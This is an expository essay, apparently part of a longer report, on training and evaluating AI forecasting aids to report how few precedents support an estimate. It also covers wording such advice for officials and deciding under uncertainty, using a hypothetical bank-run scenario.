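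Measuring the equivalent sample size requires a large set of cases with known outcomes, which the ministry lacks. Leakage would also inflate the figure for any crisis that the model remembers. The ministry could measure the equivalent sample size for a more common event, such as the failure of a small bank, and use that as a rough guide. But the results within one household survey ran from 1 to 676, so the figure for small bank failures might be far from the one for a systemic crisis.

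A model with a high equivalent sample size may still change its estimate too much or too little in response to new evidence, and Renda and colleagues found only a weak relation between models' accuracy and their confidence. If a model's knowledge of small bank failures is worth five cases, new evidence should move its estimate as far as it would move an estimate based on five cases. Li and colleagues' method for coin tosses could be adapted to check this, and small bank failures are common enough for such a test.

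## How could a model be trained to report that precedents are few?

The usual way to train a forecasting model is to score thousands of its forecasts against what happened. This can make its probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't train the model to treat a 60% forecast based on three cases differently from one based on 48.

### Two forecasts of 60%

Suppose three bank runs are on record and two of them spread. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior ends up with a Beta(3, 2) distribution for the rate at which runs spread, with a mean of 60%. If 48 runs are on record and 29 spread, the forecaster ends up with Beta(30, 20), which also has a mean of 60%. The first forecast rests on five cases and the second on fifty, counting the two imaginary cases that the prior adds to each. The true rate will typically differ from 60% by about 20 percentage points under Beta(3, 2) and by about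 7 under Beta(30, 20).

Now a new run occurs and spreads. Both forecasts gave this a 60% chance, so both get a Brier score of 0.16. If the run had stayed contained, both would have scored 0.36. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, because the data can't show which distribution is right.

Adding more questions doesn't help if each has only one outcome. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, using 30,000 invented questions. For some of them, the probability of "yes" came from Beta(50, 10), which averages 83%. A small neural network trained on the outcomes got the average roughly right, at 78%, but reported Beta(1.4, 0.4). That is less than two cases' worth of evidence (1.4 + 0.4), when the right answer was sixty (50 + 10).

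### Why a cleverer score doesn't help

Training adjusts a model to make some number, called the loss, as small as possible. Suppose the model reports a whole distribution Q, and the loss is L(Q, 1) if the run spreads and L(Q, 0) if it doesn't. If the model's actual belief has an average of m, its expected loss is

m × L(Q, 1) + (1 − m) × L(Q, 0)

The model's actual belief affects this only through m. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) have the same m, so any report that is best for a model with one of these beliefs is also best for a model with the other. Therefore, no choice of L can make honest reporting the only best policy for both.

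Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, concluded that there seems to be no strictly proper scoring rule for second-order uncertainty, whether the outcome is a category or a number. Their formal theorem is less tidy than the argument above. Its conditions don't cover every possible loss, as they acknowledge. It also appears to rule out even losses under which no dishonest report is expected to score better than an honest one, which is too strong because the Brier score of the average forecast is such a loss.

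Developers have tried adding a penalty for narrow distributions, but the size of the penalty then largely determines how wide the reported ranges are. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, calls such measures arbitrary to a large extent, since there is no "ground truth" for how uncertain a model should be. Scoring a forecast about a probability would require observing the probability itself, but we can observe only whether the run spread. Bengs and colleagues infer that this kind of learning needs a prior, and the ministry's advisers already disagree about the prior.

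The ranges can't be fully checked against later outcomes either. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes grouping forecasts by the whole distribution the model reported and checking that events in each group happen as often as that distribution's average implies. This would expose a model whose 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time when the range is narrow but only 45% of the time when it is wide. But a model that attached Beta(30, 20) to every 60% forecast could pass, even if it had seen only three cases each time.

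### Predicting two outcomes at once

The identifiability problem disappears if the model has to predict a pair of outcomes. Suppose two new runs occur in exactly the same circumstances, so the same unknown p applies to both. Under Beta(3, 2), the first has a 60% chance of spreading. If it does, the estimate for the second rises to 4/6, or 67%, so the chance that both spread is 0.6 × 0.667, or 40%. Under Beta(30, 20), the first also has a 60% chance of spreading, but if it does, the estimate for the second rises only to 31/51, about 61%, so the chance that both spread is about 36.5%. Given enough pairs, an ordinary proper scoring rule can distinguish the two forecasts.

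Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, built a training method on this idea. Their model predicts two independent answers to the same question and may look at one while predicting the other. They compare it to a student who copies from a neighbour. An expert gains nothing by copying, so the amount a model gains shows how much it didn't know. In symbols, the variance of p is

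P(first) × [P(second, given first) − P(first)]

which for Beta(3, 2) is 0.6 × (0.667 − 0.6) = 0.04. Its square root is the 20 percentage points mentioned earlier. They proved that being calibrated about pairs is equivalent to being calibrated about both the average and the variance.

They tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, and the task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The best version reported an average squared error of 0.054, and its actual error was 0.052. They compared it with a group of eight ordinary networks, using how much the networks' predictions differed as a measure of uncertainty, which is common practice. The group implied an error of 0.014, but its actual error was 0.053. They then scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra labels. The pair model's reported error rose to 0.153, close to the actual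 0.150. The eight networks still implied 0.014, although their actual error had risen to 0.148. Their predictions hardly differed because nearly all of them were wrong in the same way.

Rare crises don't supply such pairs, because the ministry sees each situation only once. Two runs in the same country in the same week might look like a pair, but if one caused the other, their outcomes will match more often than a shared p would explain. Training on them would then make the model overstate its uncertainty about p. Even with suitable pairs, the ministry would need about 300 to have an 80% chance of telling whether Beta(3, 2) or Beta(30, 20) is right, because the two outcomes match 60% of the time under the first and 53% under the second.

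### The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator

Dai and colleagues looked for the missing information in human forecasts instead. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator works as follows:

1. A language model such as Claude Sonnet 4 reads a question and states a probability.
2. A second, much smaller language model, the calibrator, reads the question and that probability.
3. The calibrator produces five Beta distributions and a weight for each. The average of the mixture is the new forecast, and its variance is the measure of second-order uncertainty.
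4. In training, one part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the new forecast gave to what happened. This depends only on the average.
5. The other part measures how poorly the mixture matches a histogram of human forecasts on the same question. This is meant to teach the calibrator how wide the distribution should be.

The researchers collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a betting market. They trained the calibrator on questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved from August 2025 to January 2026. The calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and its expected calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027.

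Much of this gain was possible without the human forecasts. A calibrator trained on outcomes alone scored 0.128, and a standard method that rescales the probabilities scored 0.129. The test was also fairly easy, because 83% of the questions resolved "no". Always answering 17% would have scored about 0.141, better than Claude's unaided forecasts, although nobody could have known in advance to answer 17%. The human crowd scored 0.061.

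The widths matter more to the ministry than the averages. Dai and colleagues report that forecasts with a larger variance had larger errors, and that variance was a more reliable guide to error than asking the language model how confident it was. This makes variance useful for spotting doubtful forecasts, but it doesn't show that the calibrator's widths reflect the amount of evidence. A Beta distribution centred near 50% is wider than an equally well-supported one near 5%, and forecasts near 50% have larger errors anyway. Hoarau proved that if a model passes the grouping test, the width doesn't help predict the outcome once the average is known. The model's expected Brier score at an average of m is m(1 − m), whatever the width. So the errors of a well-calibrated forecaster can't show whether its widths are right.

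### Does disagreement mean that precedents are few?

The calibrator treats disagreement among people as a sign of second-order uncertainty, which is sometimes reasonable. For example, the ministry's advisers disagree about contagion partly because they have so few cases.

But people can agree while knowing very little, as they would about the first toss of the trick coin. If ten advisers know the same two bank runs and use a uniform prior, they will all say 75%. The calibrator would then learn to report a narrow range even though the record has two cases. British planners agreed on a 3% annual chance of an influenza pandemic, a figure based on three pandemics.

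People can also disagree when cases are plentiful, because they hold different theories or want different outcomes. For Polymarket, which supplied about 63% of the questions, the histogram shows how the market price moved over time, not how much people disagreed. A price can swing widely because plenty of good evidence is arriving, or stay still because nobody has learned anything.

A model trained on human forecasts can also learn their biases. When Dai and colleagues pulled the training forecasts halfway towards 50%, the calibrator's Brier score worsened from 0.126 to 0.157.

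It might be better to ask forecasters a further question, such as what probability they would give if one more run spread. Someone relying on three cases should move from 60% to about 67%, and someone relying on 48 should move to about 61%. The answers would provide the same information as a pair of outcomes without waiting for a second crisis, but they could be wrong, and nobody could score them directly.

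### Rewards for calibration

Many recent models learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the program rewards only correct answers, the model has an incentive to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a probability q that its answer is right, and use the reward

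c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p and by choosing the answer with the highest p.

If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, an answer with an honestly reported 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average. An answer sure to be wrong, with a reported 0% chance of being right, would earn 0. Training would therefore teach the model to give answers that are sure to be wrong.

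Damani and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 questions that each required two paragraphs of evidence, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of them. The model's expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Their accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). So a model can learn to lower its stated probability when evidence is missing.

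However, this training wouldn't teach the model to report that precedents are few. A missing paragraph makes the answer less likely to be right, which shows up in the outcomes. But the correct probability is 60% whether the record is 2 of 3 runs or 29 of 48, so the reward would be the same.

Training can also make a model overconfident when it forecasts events that depend partly on luck. A popular training algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested it on invented questions in 20 categories, each with a known chance of "yes". The trained model predicted "yes" with 99% probability for every category where the true chance was above 50%, and with 1% probability for every category where it was below. GRPO also led to overconfident predictions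 of the results of real gene experiments, with a calibration error of 0.29.

The fault comes from dividing each score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70% and the model's forecasts cluster there. Raising a forecast by one point improves the logarithmic score by about 0.014 when the event happens and worsens it by about 0.033 when it doesn't, so the effects cancel out on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two effects equal in size. The 70% of outcomes that push the forecast up then outweigh the 30% that push it down, and the forecast rises to the maximum. Removing the division cut the calibration error on the gene experiments to 0.04.

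Reinforcement learning can work well where outcomes are plentiful. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained an open model on 4,972 questions about whether an index of disruption would jump in the next month. Its Brier score on later questions was 0.079, compared with 0.095 for always stating the historical rate and 0.120 for GPT-5. The model also went from using base rates in 9% of its answers to using them in 50%, without being instructed to. But the training data began in 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of the COVID-19 shock. That is sensible for studying normal months, but it means the result is little evidence of how the model would handle another shock like COVID-19.

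### Learning from exact answers

A model can also learn from the correct probability instead of from outcomes. In Bayesian teaching (Qiu et al., 2026), a language model learns to imitate the predictions of a program that applies Bayes's theorem exactly. If both past runs spread and the prior is uniform, the program gives the next run a 75% chance of spreading, and the language model trains on that figure whether or not the run spreads.

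Training on the program's exact answers has two advantages when precedents are few. First, an exact answer contains much less noise than an outcome. You would need about 470 outcomes to estimate a 75% rate to within two percentage points (one standard error), while the program computes it directly. Second, the program can supply the whole distribution, so the model can learn to give a wider range for 2 of 3 than for 29 of 48.

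The method requires knowing the prior and which cases are independent, so it suits invented worlds, where the designer decides both. There the designer can observe p itself, which Bengs and colleagues said no real data could provide, and can run each situation twice to produce as many pairs as training requires. The toy experiment by Dai and colleagues is somewhat encouraging. When their network was also trained on 1,000 draws from each true distribution, it reported Beta(44.8, 9.1) instead of Beta(1.4, 0.4), close to the correct Beta(50, 10).

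However, Murphy (2026) found in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that applying Bayes's theorem to a language model's own likelihood estimates gave less accurate forecasts than letting the model revise its probability informally. This fits the earlier finding that prompts encouraging Bayesian reasoning made forecasts worse.

### Declining to answer

It may be simpler to train the model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

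This rule fails to distinguish chance from ignorance. A model following it would make no prediction about the toss of a coin known to be fair, although nobody could know more about the toss. It would also make no prediction about a bank run with a 60% chance of spreading, regardless of whether that figure came from three cases or 48.

The pair method avoids this by comparing the probability of an answer before and after the model sees someone else give the same answer. For a run that spreads, the ratio is 0.6/0.667, or 90%, under Beta(3, 2), and about 99% under Beta(30, 20). A system that answered only when the ratio was above 95% would decline to answer in the first case and answer in the second. Johnson and colleagues used this ratio to filter a small model's statements about the digits of π. For a given number of answers, the filter let through about as many false statements as other common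 filters, or fewer. They also used the ratio in a simple game to choose routes across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. When the model couldn't see the patch, it went round the lake.

An official who must decide by Monday can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice. A model trained to decline should therefore withhold only claims the evidence doesn't support, such as a narrow range for the rate of contagion based on one precedent.

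### Computing the base rate outside the model

Some of this reporting requires no training. If the language model lists the comparable cases and an ordinary program applies the Beta formula, the program can print the number of cases and the range every time.

Simple calculations are also hard to beat. Murphy compared four forecasting systems built on language models with a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies. Only one of the four beat the baseline overall by a margin that chance couldn't easily explain. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

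A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one's forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined language models' forecasts with outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical programs on 4,974 questions. The best language model had a Brier score about 25% worse than the outside forecasts, yet combining them improved on the outside forecasts by about 3%. The language models made larger corrections where fewer people had traded or made forecasts, which may be because small crowds miss more. If so, language models might also help more with obscure crises, but a question that few people forecast can still have many precedents.

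The system also limits how much it learns from a short record. It calculates one set of weights from all past questions and another from past questions from the same source, then gives the source's own weights a share of

n / (n + 50)

where n is the number of resolved questions from that source. With two resolved questions the share is 4%, and with fifty it is half. This is partial pooling again, applied to trust in forecasters instead of to bank runs. The 50 is a fixed choice, much like the number of imaginary cases in a prior.

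When the language models were given the outside forecast before making their own, the benefit of combining the two forecasts fell by about half. The ministry should therefore get the language model's estimate before giving it the calculated base rate.

Even if a program does the arithmetic, the language model still has to count the cases correctly, without counting several documents about one case as several cases. Counting independent cases may therefore be the most useful skill to train. It is also much easier to score than second-order uncertainty, because each invented record has a correct count.

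### A proposed training set

Unlike the controlled test described earlier, the proposed training set would group its questions into matched sets. Nobody appears to have built one quite like it. Within each set, only the number of independent cases would change, while the country, the length of the text and the correct estimate would stay the same. Every text would state or imply a uniform prior.

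| Version | What the model reads | Correct estimate | Correct 90% range | Estimate after one more independent case that spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few cases | 3 separate runs, 2 of which spread | 60% | 25% to 90% | 67% |
| Many cases | 48 separate runs, 29 of which spread | 60% | 48% to 71% | 61% |
| Many documents | 48 documents about 3 runs, 2 of which spread | 60% | 25% to 90% | 67% |
| Copied outcomes | 48 runs in 3 waves, where every run in a wave ends like the first, and 2 waves spread | 60% | 25% to 90% | 67% |

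The model would have to give the number of independent cases as well as the three figures on the right, and training would penalise its answers according to their distance from the exact ones. It couldn't do well by looking at the estimate, which is always 60% within this set. It also couldn't rely on the number of documents or runs, because three of the versions contain 48 items but only one of those has 48 independent cases.

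Other sets should have different estimates and different priors, including sceptical ones. Otherwise the model may learn to treat every possible value of an unknown rate as equally likely, and apply that assumption in fields where it is wrong. The stories should also cover events other than bank runs and mostly leave the counts unstated, so that the model has to work them out from the text.

The designer could also train the model by drawing two new outcomes from the same p and scoring its forecast for the pair. This rewards the right range using only outcomes, so it would be a good check that the model hasn't just memorised the Beta formula.

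### Models that flag everything

A model could correctly flag every question with few precedents by attaching the same warning to all its answers. That warning would be useless to an official, because it wouldn't distinguish the bank run from a routine loan forecast. Training therefore has to penalize unnecessary warnings.

One way is to have the model estimate the probability that a record is thin, defined here as having fewer than five independent cases, and grade the estimates with the Brier score, where lower is better. If half the records are thin, a model that always outputs 100% scores 0.5, one that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and one that counts the cases correctly scores 0.

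Ranges need their own penalty. A standard score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The designer can calculate this in an invented world, where the true rate is known. A range of 0% to 100% always scores 1, while the correct range scores about 0.75 on average with three cases and about 0.28 with 48. The model therefore loses most by giving the full range when it has many cases.

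The training set also needs questions where one case is enough, like the one about marbles from single-coloured bags. Without them, the model would learn to give a wide range whenever it has few cases, even for something as uniform as the melting point of bismuth. The proportion of questions with few precedents matters too, because a model trained mostly on them may learn to expect few precedents.

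### Would the skill transfer to real crises?

Calibration training carries over only partly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on six other sets of questions, still much better than the 0.40 it had before training. On 3,208 questions from another betting market, Dai and colleagues' calibrator reduced one model's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059, while standard rescaling increased the error.

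Training can also damage other abilities. In one version of their mathematics experiment, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This version had the best calibration of all those they tested, but its accuracy on other subjects fell sharply. An adviser would be worse overall if it described its ignorance well but knew less than before.

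If a model is trained on crises in made-up countries, its skill at counting cases will probably carry over to real crises better than its skill at choosing a prior. The clues to how many cases there are, such as two articles naming the same bank in the same week, look much the same in fiction and in a real archive. Choosing a sensible prior requires knowledge of real banks, which the model can't get from a made-up country.

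Common events can be used to test this with real documents. Suppose a supervisor has files on 400 failures of small banks, some of which were followed by deposit losses at other banks. The supervisor could remove the names, show the model three failures chosen at random, and ask for a range for how often other banks lose deposits. That range could be compared with the rate in the other 397 files, which is known to within two or three percentage points. Two more failures from the same files would make a real pair. If the model gave the same range after three files as after 100, it would have failed to transfer the skill even to an ordinary banking problem.

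Passing the test would be good evidence that the model can read a small record properly, but the ministry's two bank runs, unlike the three files, weren't chosen at random. Some training stories should therefore describe how the archive was compiled and have exact answers that account for the cases it left out.

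## How should the advice be worded and acted on?

An AI decision aid that counts its cases correctly can still mislead an official by wording the answer badly. In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, point out that this could have meant a 90% chance, or only a 60% chance if "high confidence" meant that most analysts thought the claim was likely to be true. The difference mattered for the debate about invading Iraq, but there was little discussion of it at the time.

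### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

US intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) known as ICD 203. They express likelihood with one of seven terms, each of which stands for a range of percentages. Confidence describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that senior readers were confused when the two appeared together. "We have low confidence that contagion is likely" sounds a lot like "contagion is unlikely", but it means that the evidence for a fairly high probability is poor.

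The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also has two scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the likelihood terms differently from the intelligence agencies:

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
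| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance of contagion "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Language models have presumably been trained on both kinds of report, so a decision aid should give the percentage as well as the word.

The IPCC's confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a confidence level is not a probability, and that "about as likely as not" must not stand for a lack of knowledge. An adviser with no idea whether the run will spread shouldn't just say "50%".

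Both systems have weaknesses. Intelligence agencies don't all mean the same thing by confidence. According to NIU, all of them emphasise source quality most, but some also consider how many assumptions the judgement needs, how hard the question is, or whether someone may be deceiving them. Friedman and Zeckhauser object to counting sources, since one decisive source can be enough.

The IPCC's confidence scale is least helpful when evidence is scarcest. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, an IPCC report should state both facts and give no confidence level. This is reasonable in a scientific assessment, but a finance ministry told "limited evidence, low agreement" would still have to decide within days. Agreement among advisers can also mislead when they all rely on the same two bank runs.

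The IPCC doesn't follow the intelligence agencies' rule of putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, quotes one of its findings, that if carbon dioxide doubled, the world would "very likely" eventually warm by less than 5°C, with "medium confidence" in brackets. Climate scientists may be used to this, but an official reading it for the first time could easily take "medium" as a correction to "very likely".

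### How far could the estimate move?

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single confidence level with three separate statements. For the bank run, these might be:

| Statement | Bank run |
|---|---|
| How reliable is the evidence? | There are two cases, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior |
| How widely do reasonable opinions range? | From 25% to 75% |
| How far could new information move the estimate? | To 20% or 70% by Sunday night |

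The last statement covers only what people could learn with the time and money available. Unlike the ICD 203 and IPCC scales, it directly helps an official decide whether to wait.

Two decisions by American presidents show why this matters. In autumn 2010 intelligence officials told Barack Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to learn more, and the occupants could have left at any time. Obama ordered the raid after the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95% and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.

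In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar had a military purpose, but they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme. The reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, and they could keep watching it. George W. Bush decided not to attack, although his analysts were more certain than Obama's. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute this partly to what each president could still learn, but Bush also said his policy required an imminent threat.

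They then tested whether officials respond to such statements. At the National War College, 223 national security professionals read three invented proposals, including a raid to free hostages. Each proposal came with a probability and the three statements about confidence, which the researchers varied at random. When analysts agreed with one another, support for gathering more information averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale if the estimate could change substantially, and 4.3 if it could not. When analysts disagreed, support was at least 5.0 either way, so officials wanted to wait for more information even after reading that it was unlikely to help.

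The experiment shows that officials notice these distinctions, but not that they make better decisions as a result. The third statement is also an odd measure of confidence. It would rate a guess about a war in 2030 as more confident if nobody could learn much more about the war now. An official should therefore read the third statement as advice about timing, and judge the evidence by the number of cases.

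### Two versions of the advice

Here is an overconfident answer to the finance ministry's question:

> Contagion is very likely (95%). Runs of this kind spread quickly to other banks, as they did in both comparable episodes. The ministry should guarantee all deposits before markets open on Monday.

A better answer would be:

> The chance that the run spreads to other banks is about 40%. Support for this figure is weak because only two comparable bank runs are on record. Both spread, but runs that stayed at one bank may be missing from the archive. Those two runs alone suggest 75%, while all 42 recorded financial panics suggest 34%. The estimate is closer to the lower figure because most depositors now have insurance, which is the main difference from the two earlier runs. The most useful thing to learn is whether other banks hold the bonds that caused this bank's losses, which supervisors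 can report by 8 p.m. on Sunday. The chance rises to about 70% if they do and falls to about 20% if they don't.

The 40% is the earlier partial-pooling estimate of 42%, rounded. The 70% and 20% figures are consistent with it if there is a 40% chance that other banks hold the bonds (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%).

The second answer is three or four times as long, but an official can read it in a minute. The phrase "history shows" in the first answer hides that the history consists of two cases. The first answer also recommends a guarantee without mentioning what it would cost, and the right decision depends on that cost.

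### When scarcity changes the decision

Suppose a guarantee costs C and would reliably prevent a loss of L. If the chance of contagion is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the guarantee is worth buying when

p > C / L

If the guarantee costs £20 billion and prevents a loss of £40 billion, the threshold is 50%. After the same two bank runs, the sceptical adviser's estimate is 25% and the estimate from a uniform prior is 75%. Doing nothing costs £10 billion on average under the first estimate, which is less than the guarantee, and £30 billion under the second, which is more. Whether to offer the guarantee therefore depends on the prior, and the two cases can't settle which prior is right.

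If the guarantee costs £2 billion, the threshold is 5%. Both estimates are far above it, so both advisers should recommend the guarantee despite their different priors. If it costs £36 billion, the threshold is 90% and neither should recommend it. For these two advisers, the shortage of precedents affects the decision only if the guarantee costs between £10 billion and £30 billion.

A guarantee's effectiveness can be as uncertain as the probability of contagion. If a guarantee would stop contagion only half the time, the probability of contagion needed to justify it doubles. The £2 billion guarantee is still easily worth buying, but the £20 billion one would only break even if contagion were certain. An AI decision aid should therefore report how well guarantees have worked before, though there may be only one or two precedents for that too.

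### Choosing with a range

When the threshold falls inside the range of reasonable estimates, the ministry can act on its best estimate. At 40%, doing nothing costs £16 billion on average, so the ministry wouldn't pay £20 billion for a guarantee. Some decision theorists think this ignores how poorly supported the 40% is.

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, proposes that the higher the stakes, the better supported a belief must be before anyone relies on it. The forecaster reports several nested ranges. The narrowest might be the single figure of 40%, which deserves little confidence, and a wider one might be 25% to 75%. The policymaker then uses a range that suits the stakes. The 40% figure is good enough for deciding whether to call in extra staff for the weekend, but the policymaker might use the wider range for a £20 billion guarantee.

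Once the range is fixed, Hill's proposal works with several rules for choosing an option. Under one rule, the ministry judges each option by its worst average result within the range. Doing nothing could cost £30 billion on average (75% of £40 billion), while the guarantee costs £20 billion, so the ministry buys the guarantee. Under another rule, the ministry prefers an option only if it is better throughout the range, and neither option is here.

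The proposal also sensibly has experts supply the ranges and the policymaker decide how much caution the decision needs. An AI decision aid that reported only one cautious-looking range would mix the two jobs, because nobody could tell how much of the range's width came from the evidence and how much from caution the system had added.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that rules that treat poorly supported probabilities differently from well-supported ones can lead people to avoid information and to care about money they have already spent. For example, an official might prefer not to read a free report because they foresee that it would lead to a choice that looks wrong today. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such trade-offs arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. Hill thinks that using a single probability in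 these cases causes worse problems. That may be right for a decision made once, but the ministry expects an important report on Sunday, and a rule that might lead an official to ignore it has a real drawback.

The worst-case version's recommendation also depends on which option's costs are uncertain. If the guarantee might encourage reckless lending and end up costing anything from £10 billion to £45 billion, its worst result would be worse than that of doing nothing, so the same cautious official would refuse it.

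Minimax regret is a different approach, and it can work without any probabilities. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one would have been, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. At a cost of £20 billion the two options tie, so suppose the guarantee costs £18 billion:

| Regret, in £ billion | Run spreads | Run stays at one bank | Largest regret |
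|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The ministry buys the guarantee. With only these two options, minimax regret amounts to assuming a 50% chance of contagion, since the ministry buys whenever the guarantee costs less than half the loss. This is less extreme than judging by the worst case, but it seems odd that a method that uses no probabilities is equivalent to assuming 50%.

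The usual objection is that an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the ministry could also sell investors insurance against a wider crisis, which would gain it £10 billion if the run stayed at one bank and lose it £60 billion in all if the run spread. The insurance has a largest regret of £42 billion, so the ministry rejects it. But the possible £10 billion gain raises the guarantee's largest regret from £18 billion to £28 billion. The largest regret from doing nothing remains £22 billion, so the ministry now does nothing instead of offering the guarantee. An AI decision aid that listed extra options to make its advice look thorough could reverse the ministry's decision in this way.

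All these approaches favour the guarantee at a cost of £2 billion, except that the rule comparing worst cases does not if the cost could reach £45 billion. The ministry needs to choose between the approaches only when the decision is close, and then it may do better to look for a step it can reverse.

### Steps that can be reversed

The ministry could spend the weekend drafting the guarantee and arranging emergency loans, and decide on Sunday night whether to announce anything. Suppose the guarantee costs £20 billion. If the ministry decided now, using the 40% estimate, it would do nothing, at an average cost of £16 billion. If it waits for the supervisors' report, there is a 40% chance that the report shows other banks hold the bonds, and the ministry then pays £20 billion for the guarantee. Otherwise it does nothing, at an average cost of £8 billion. The average cost across both cases is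 £12.8 billion, which is £3.2 billion less than if it decided now, so the report is worth £3.2 billion. If the guarantee costs £2 billion, the ministry should buy it whatever the report contains, so waiting has no value.

In their review of the 1976 swine flu programme, Neustadt and Fineberg argued for separating the decision to order the vaccine from the decision to use it. In the chapter *Reflections*, they say the government could have ordered the vaccine at once and begun vaccinating only after an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics told them that the programme could have been planned and people vaccinated within two months if swine flu had reappeared.

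Waiting has its own risks, an objection the CDC's staff raised in 1976. In the bank run, a delay that raised the chance of contagion by eight percentage points would cost about £3.2 billion, as much as the report is worth. Some steps are also harder to reverse than they look. A leaked draft of the guarantee could frighten depositors at healthy banks, and depositors might move their money just before a temporary guarantee expired.

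### What would change the decision, and by when?

Russell Alexander was the committee member whose question about stockpiling went unanswered in 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg generalize his question by asking what evidence, about what and by when, would make the government change course, and to what. They recommend asking this partly because doctors disliked giving probabilities and thought it unprofessional to do so in front of laymen. A doctor who won't estimate the probability of a pandemic may still be willing to say that no new cases by August would be a reason to stop.

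The question also makes people list their assumptions. *Reflections* names more than a dozen behind the vaccination plan, including one dose per person, high-yield eggs and no need for new liability laws, though Congress did have to pass one. The government's auditors had recommended fixed points for formal review, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought these would achieve little unless officials had first written down their assumptions.

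For the bank run, the answer might be, "Announce the guarantee if supervisors find the same bonds at three or more other banks by 8 p.m. on Sunday, or if any other bank loses 5% of its deposits in a day." These figures are partly arbitrary, since two bank runs can't show whether 5% is the right level. Writing them down still helps, because officials can't later decide that whatever happened supports what they already wanted. ODNI similarly asks analysts to name indicators that would alter their judgements. The plan should also set a date for reconsidering it from scratch, because a list can't include every surprise. In March 1976, for example, hardly anyone expected a nerve disorder to stop the programme.

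### How people respond to stated uncertainty

Many officials worry that exact percentages will seem more scientific than they are. The argument is an old one in intelligence, and a CIA article describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages in two of its main series of reports in 1976. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested the worry on national security professionals and found that numbers didn't make them more willing to support risky action. Officials can also be overconfident themselves, and an overconfident system would add to the problem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, covers how overconfident they are and how to correct it.

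Showing users an AI system's uncertainty can have effects that its designers didn't intend. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and an AI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, while the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. Scoring the steps made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere, perhaps because the scores already felt like a check. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The model was old and its uncertainty scores may have been poor, so better scores might have helped more.

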